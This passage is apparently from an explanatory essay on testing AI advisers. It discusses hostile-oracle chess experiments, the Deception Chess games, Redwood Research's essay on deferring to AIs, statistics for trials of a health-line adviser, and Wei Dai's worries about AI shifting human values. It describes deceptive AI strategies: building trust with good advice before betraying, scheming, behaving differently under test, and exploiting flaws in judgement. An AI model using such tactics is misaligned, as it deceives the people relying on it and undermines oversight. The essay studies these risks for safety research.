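Five conversations about puzzles can't show what people would learn over years. Still, the result suggests that experience of an adviser is not enough unless people also find out when it was wrong. The health service's callers often won't find out. A man whose chest pain goes away will never know whether staying at home was reasonable or just lucky. The service can collect hospital records and learn from them on its callers' behalf, but for some kinds of advice no such records exist.

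### Chess with an adviser who may want you to lose

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed studying the problem in chess, where computers already play far better than people. An "oracle" here is an AI that can act only by sending messages, so it is an extreme case of an AI adviser.

In the proposed game, the player is randomly given either a friendly version of an AI adviser, which tries to help the player win, or a hostile version, which tries to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each version but not which one they have. The hostile version is likely enough that always ignoring the adviser would be better than always obeying it, so the player can benefit from the adviser only by telling good advice from bad.

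The researchers would first train AI systems for every role, including the player, over millions of games. Humans could then take over as the player. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then switch only to a move the adviser suggested. This would show when the advice changed the player's mind. The main result would be the lowest probability of the adviser being friendly at which it is still worth listening to. A threshold of 20% would be better than 40%, because people could then benefit even from an adviser they had strong reasons to distrust.

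A hostile adviser can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to give mostly good advice and wait for a position in which a bad move looks good. A friendly adviser may struggle to persuade the player, because the best move may look strange to a human. It can try to explain the move, but a hostile adviser can give the same explanation.

A good record is weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and a hostile adviser gives only good advice for the first 20 moves in nine games out of ten. After 20 good moves, the chance that the adviser is friendly rises only from 50% to about 53%.

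Miller and colleagues also explain why following advice doesn't always mean trusting it. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a guess has a 10% chance of winning. A friendly adviser names the right door and a hostile one names a wrong door. Even if the adviser is 85% likely to be hostile, it makes sense to obey, because that gives a 15% chance of winning. A patient who has run out of treatments may follow a chatbot's suggestion for the same reason. A live trial that used obedience as a measure of trust would wrongly conclude that the patient trusted the chatbot.

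### The deception chess games

Members of the online forum LessWrong later tried a simpler version with human advisers. In each game, the player faced a computer opponent and had three advisers who were stronger at chess, one honest and two deceptive. The advisers discussed each move with the player in a group chat.

*Deception Chess* reports that the player, Alex, won the first game but thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could do much damage. He also made up a warning that Alex's queen might get trapped, which turned out to be correct and may have saved Alex from a losing move. The honest adviser recommended a sound sacrifice, but Alex turned it down because it looked suspicious.

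In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger. The honest adviser insisted that capturing a rook would be a terrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took a deceiver's advice to capture it. The move cost him his queen and soon the game. Afterwards he was sure that the person who had recommended it was a liar.

The organiser completed only two games, one win and one loss, which is too few to show how well people resist deception. The second game fits the idea that a wider gap in skill makes honest advice harder to recognise, but the player also misunderstood some of the notation and didn't realise that there were two liars. The games do show that a player can win despite misjudging an adviser, since Alex won while trusting a liar, and counting only wins would have missed that danger.

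Alex also found that judging a suggested move was much easier than thinking of it, and the advisers suggested many good moves that Alex would not have considered. People may therefore be able to use advice from a source they distrust if they can check each suggestion. Alex doubted that this would still work if the gap in skill were much larger.

### How much real advice resembles chess

Chess is a demanding test of deception but an easy test of judgement, because everyone agrees on who won.

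| | Chess | A career change | A national economic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people learn the result | Within hours | After years | After years, if ever |
| What counts as success | Winning | Whatever the person values, which may change | Voters and experts disagree |
| Whether anyone can try again | Yes, from the same position | Not the same person at the same age | Not in the same conditions |
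| Whether researchers can tell which advice was bad | A chess program can check every move | Only on average, by comparing many people | Rarely, as there is one country and much else changes |

A live trial could still show whether a career adviser helps people on average, if thousands take part and agree beforehand on what counts as success, but it could not show this for advice to one government about one decision. An adviser in these areas can also influence what people regard as success, which a chess adviser cannot do.

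In another respect, chess is harder than real life, because the hostile adviser is trying to make the player lose. Most bad advice today comes from systems that make mistakes or tell users what they want to hear. If people can cope with a hostile expert in chess, that is encouraging for less extreme cases, but ordinary advisers may still be useful even if people fail that test.

### When deferring to an adviser would be justified

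People defer to experts whose work they can't judge. A patient lets a surgeon operate because the hospital tracks results, a regulator can take away the surgeon's licence, and another surgeon can give a second opinion. People can come to trust an AI adviser in the same way on questions where somebody records the results.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the much harder case of letting AI systems do almost all the work of managing the risks from AI, including designing their successors and making strategic decisions. Its two main conditions are that the AIs are not secretly working against people, and that they are both able and willing to do good work that nobody can check.

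The essay recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because stronger ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. People could also hand over some tasks first and keep others, such as strategy, for themselves. The first systems would only need to be good enough to help make the next ones wiser and more trustworthy. People would keep control of long-term decisions about values.

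The author guesses such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start. But the essay mostly assumes that people have already ruled out scheming and models that behave differently in tests, so the estimate leaves out much of what makes deference dangerous. The author also thinks deferring in a hurry would carry huge risks, and would much prefer more time.

Deferring to an AI on a question whose answer nobody can check seems reasonable only if it has done well on similar questions that people can check, and if there is good reason to think it treats both kinds of question alike. Without the second condition, its record, like the hostile chess adviser's first 20 moves, doesn't show that the rest of its advice can be trusted.

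### When everyone asks the same adviser

A trial on a few people can miss effects that depend on how many others use the adviser. Suppose the health service's adviser sends 3 more callers in every 100 to hospital than the nurses do. In a trial with 1,000 callers a month, that adds 30 patients, or about one a day across the region, and nobody waits noticeably longer. After a full release, with 10,000 callers a month, it adds 300, or about ten a day. If the emergency departments are already full, everyone then waits longer, including people who have never used the adviser.

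A larger trial of the usual kind would not solve the problem. If the service randomly assigns half its callers to the adviser, both groups go to the same hospitals and face the same queues. Longer waits harm both groups, so comparing them does not reveal that harm.

The service could instead assign whole towns to the adviser or the nurse line, if each town has its own hospital. This would show the effect on queues but require more requests, because outcomes within a town are correlated (the design effect). With 1,000 requests from each town and a correlation of 0.01, it would require about 11 times as many. A trial to find out whether the adviser triples serious harms would then take 17 months instead of less than two. Measuring waiting times would take fewer towns, because every patient has a waiting time but very few suffer serious harm.

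A trial also can't reveal a flaw that appears only in a new epidemic, and using one AI adviser for everyone exposes all callers to that flaw at once. Suppose 1,000 people call about a new illness. If nurses make independent mistakes in 5% of calls, about 50 callers get bad advice. If there is instead a 5% chance that the AI gives bad advice to everyone who calls about the illness, the expected number is also 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

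The comparison makes the nurses look slightly better than they are, because they follow the same guidelines and so share some mistakes. But they talk to each other and notice when several patients come back worse. The health service could use AI advisers from different companies and keep some nurses on the phones, in line with Collingridge's advice to keep options open. Different companies' models may still fail in the same way, as all the models in the Sichuan study were quick to recommend tests.

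When most of the world uses the same AI adviser, researchers have no separate communities to compare. Releasing it gradually can help, because they can compare countries that already have it with countries that don't yet, but people in those countries may also differ in other ways.

### Slow changes in judgement and values

Some effects might take years to appear even in one person. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised this concern in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), which argues that AI could corrupt human values while trying to help. People's values formed in particular circumstances and may be unreliable guides in very different ones, much as AI systems make strange mistakes on unfamiliar data.

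Dai suggests several ways this could happen. An AI might offer people options that part of them can't resist, like a stronger version of an addictive game. While searching for what people like most, it might find things that exploit flaws in their judgement. It might also produce a moral argument that is wrong but very persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for one.

Existing trials provide almost no evidence about the long-term effects of AI advice. Even the AI Security Institute's large trial followed people for only a few weeks. A ten-year trial would outlast many versions of the model, and it would be hard to find a control group that avoided AI advice for a decade.

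Small effects are also hard to detect in a trial. If an adviser moved the share of people who hold some moral view from 50% to 51%, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each arm to detect the change with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. A shift of that size among the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week would change the views of three million people.

Even a trial that detected a change might not show whether the change was harmful. Suppose a woman asks an AI every evening how to handle her family. Five years later she rarely sees them and says she is happier. The advice has damaged her life by the values she held at the start, but improved it by the values she holds now. Asking whether she is satisfied can't determine whether the advice harmed her, because it may have changed what satisfies her.

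An AI might change someone's values for the better, for example by talking them out of a prejudice. Books, friends and teachers change people's values too. But friends and teachers tend to pull people in different directions, while a popular AI adviser could push hundreds of millions of people the same way.

Researchers can still measure part of the problem. Before people start using an adviser, they could list the changes in themselves that they would regret, and researchers could later check whether those changes had happened. Participants could also spend a few weeks each year without the adviser, to show whether they can still make decisions on their own. Because these effects are slow, there may be time to correct them, but only if researchers record what people were like before they started. It is too late to do that for people who already use chatbots.
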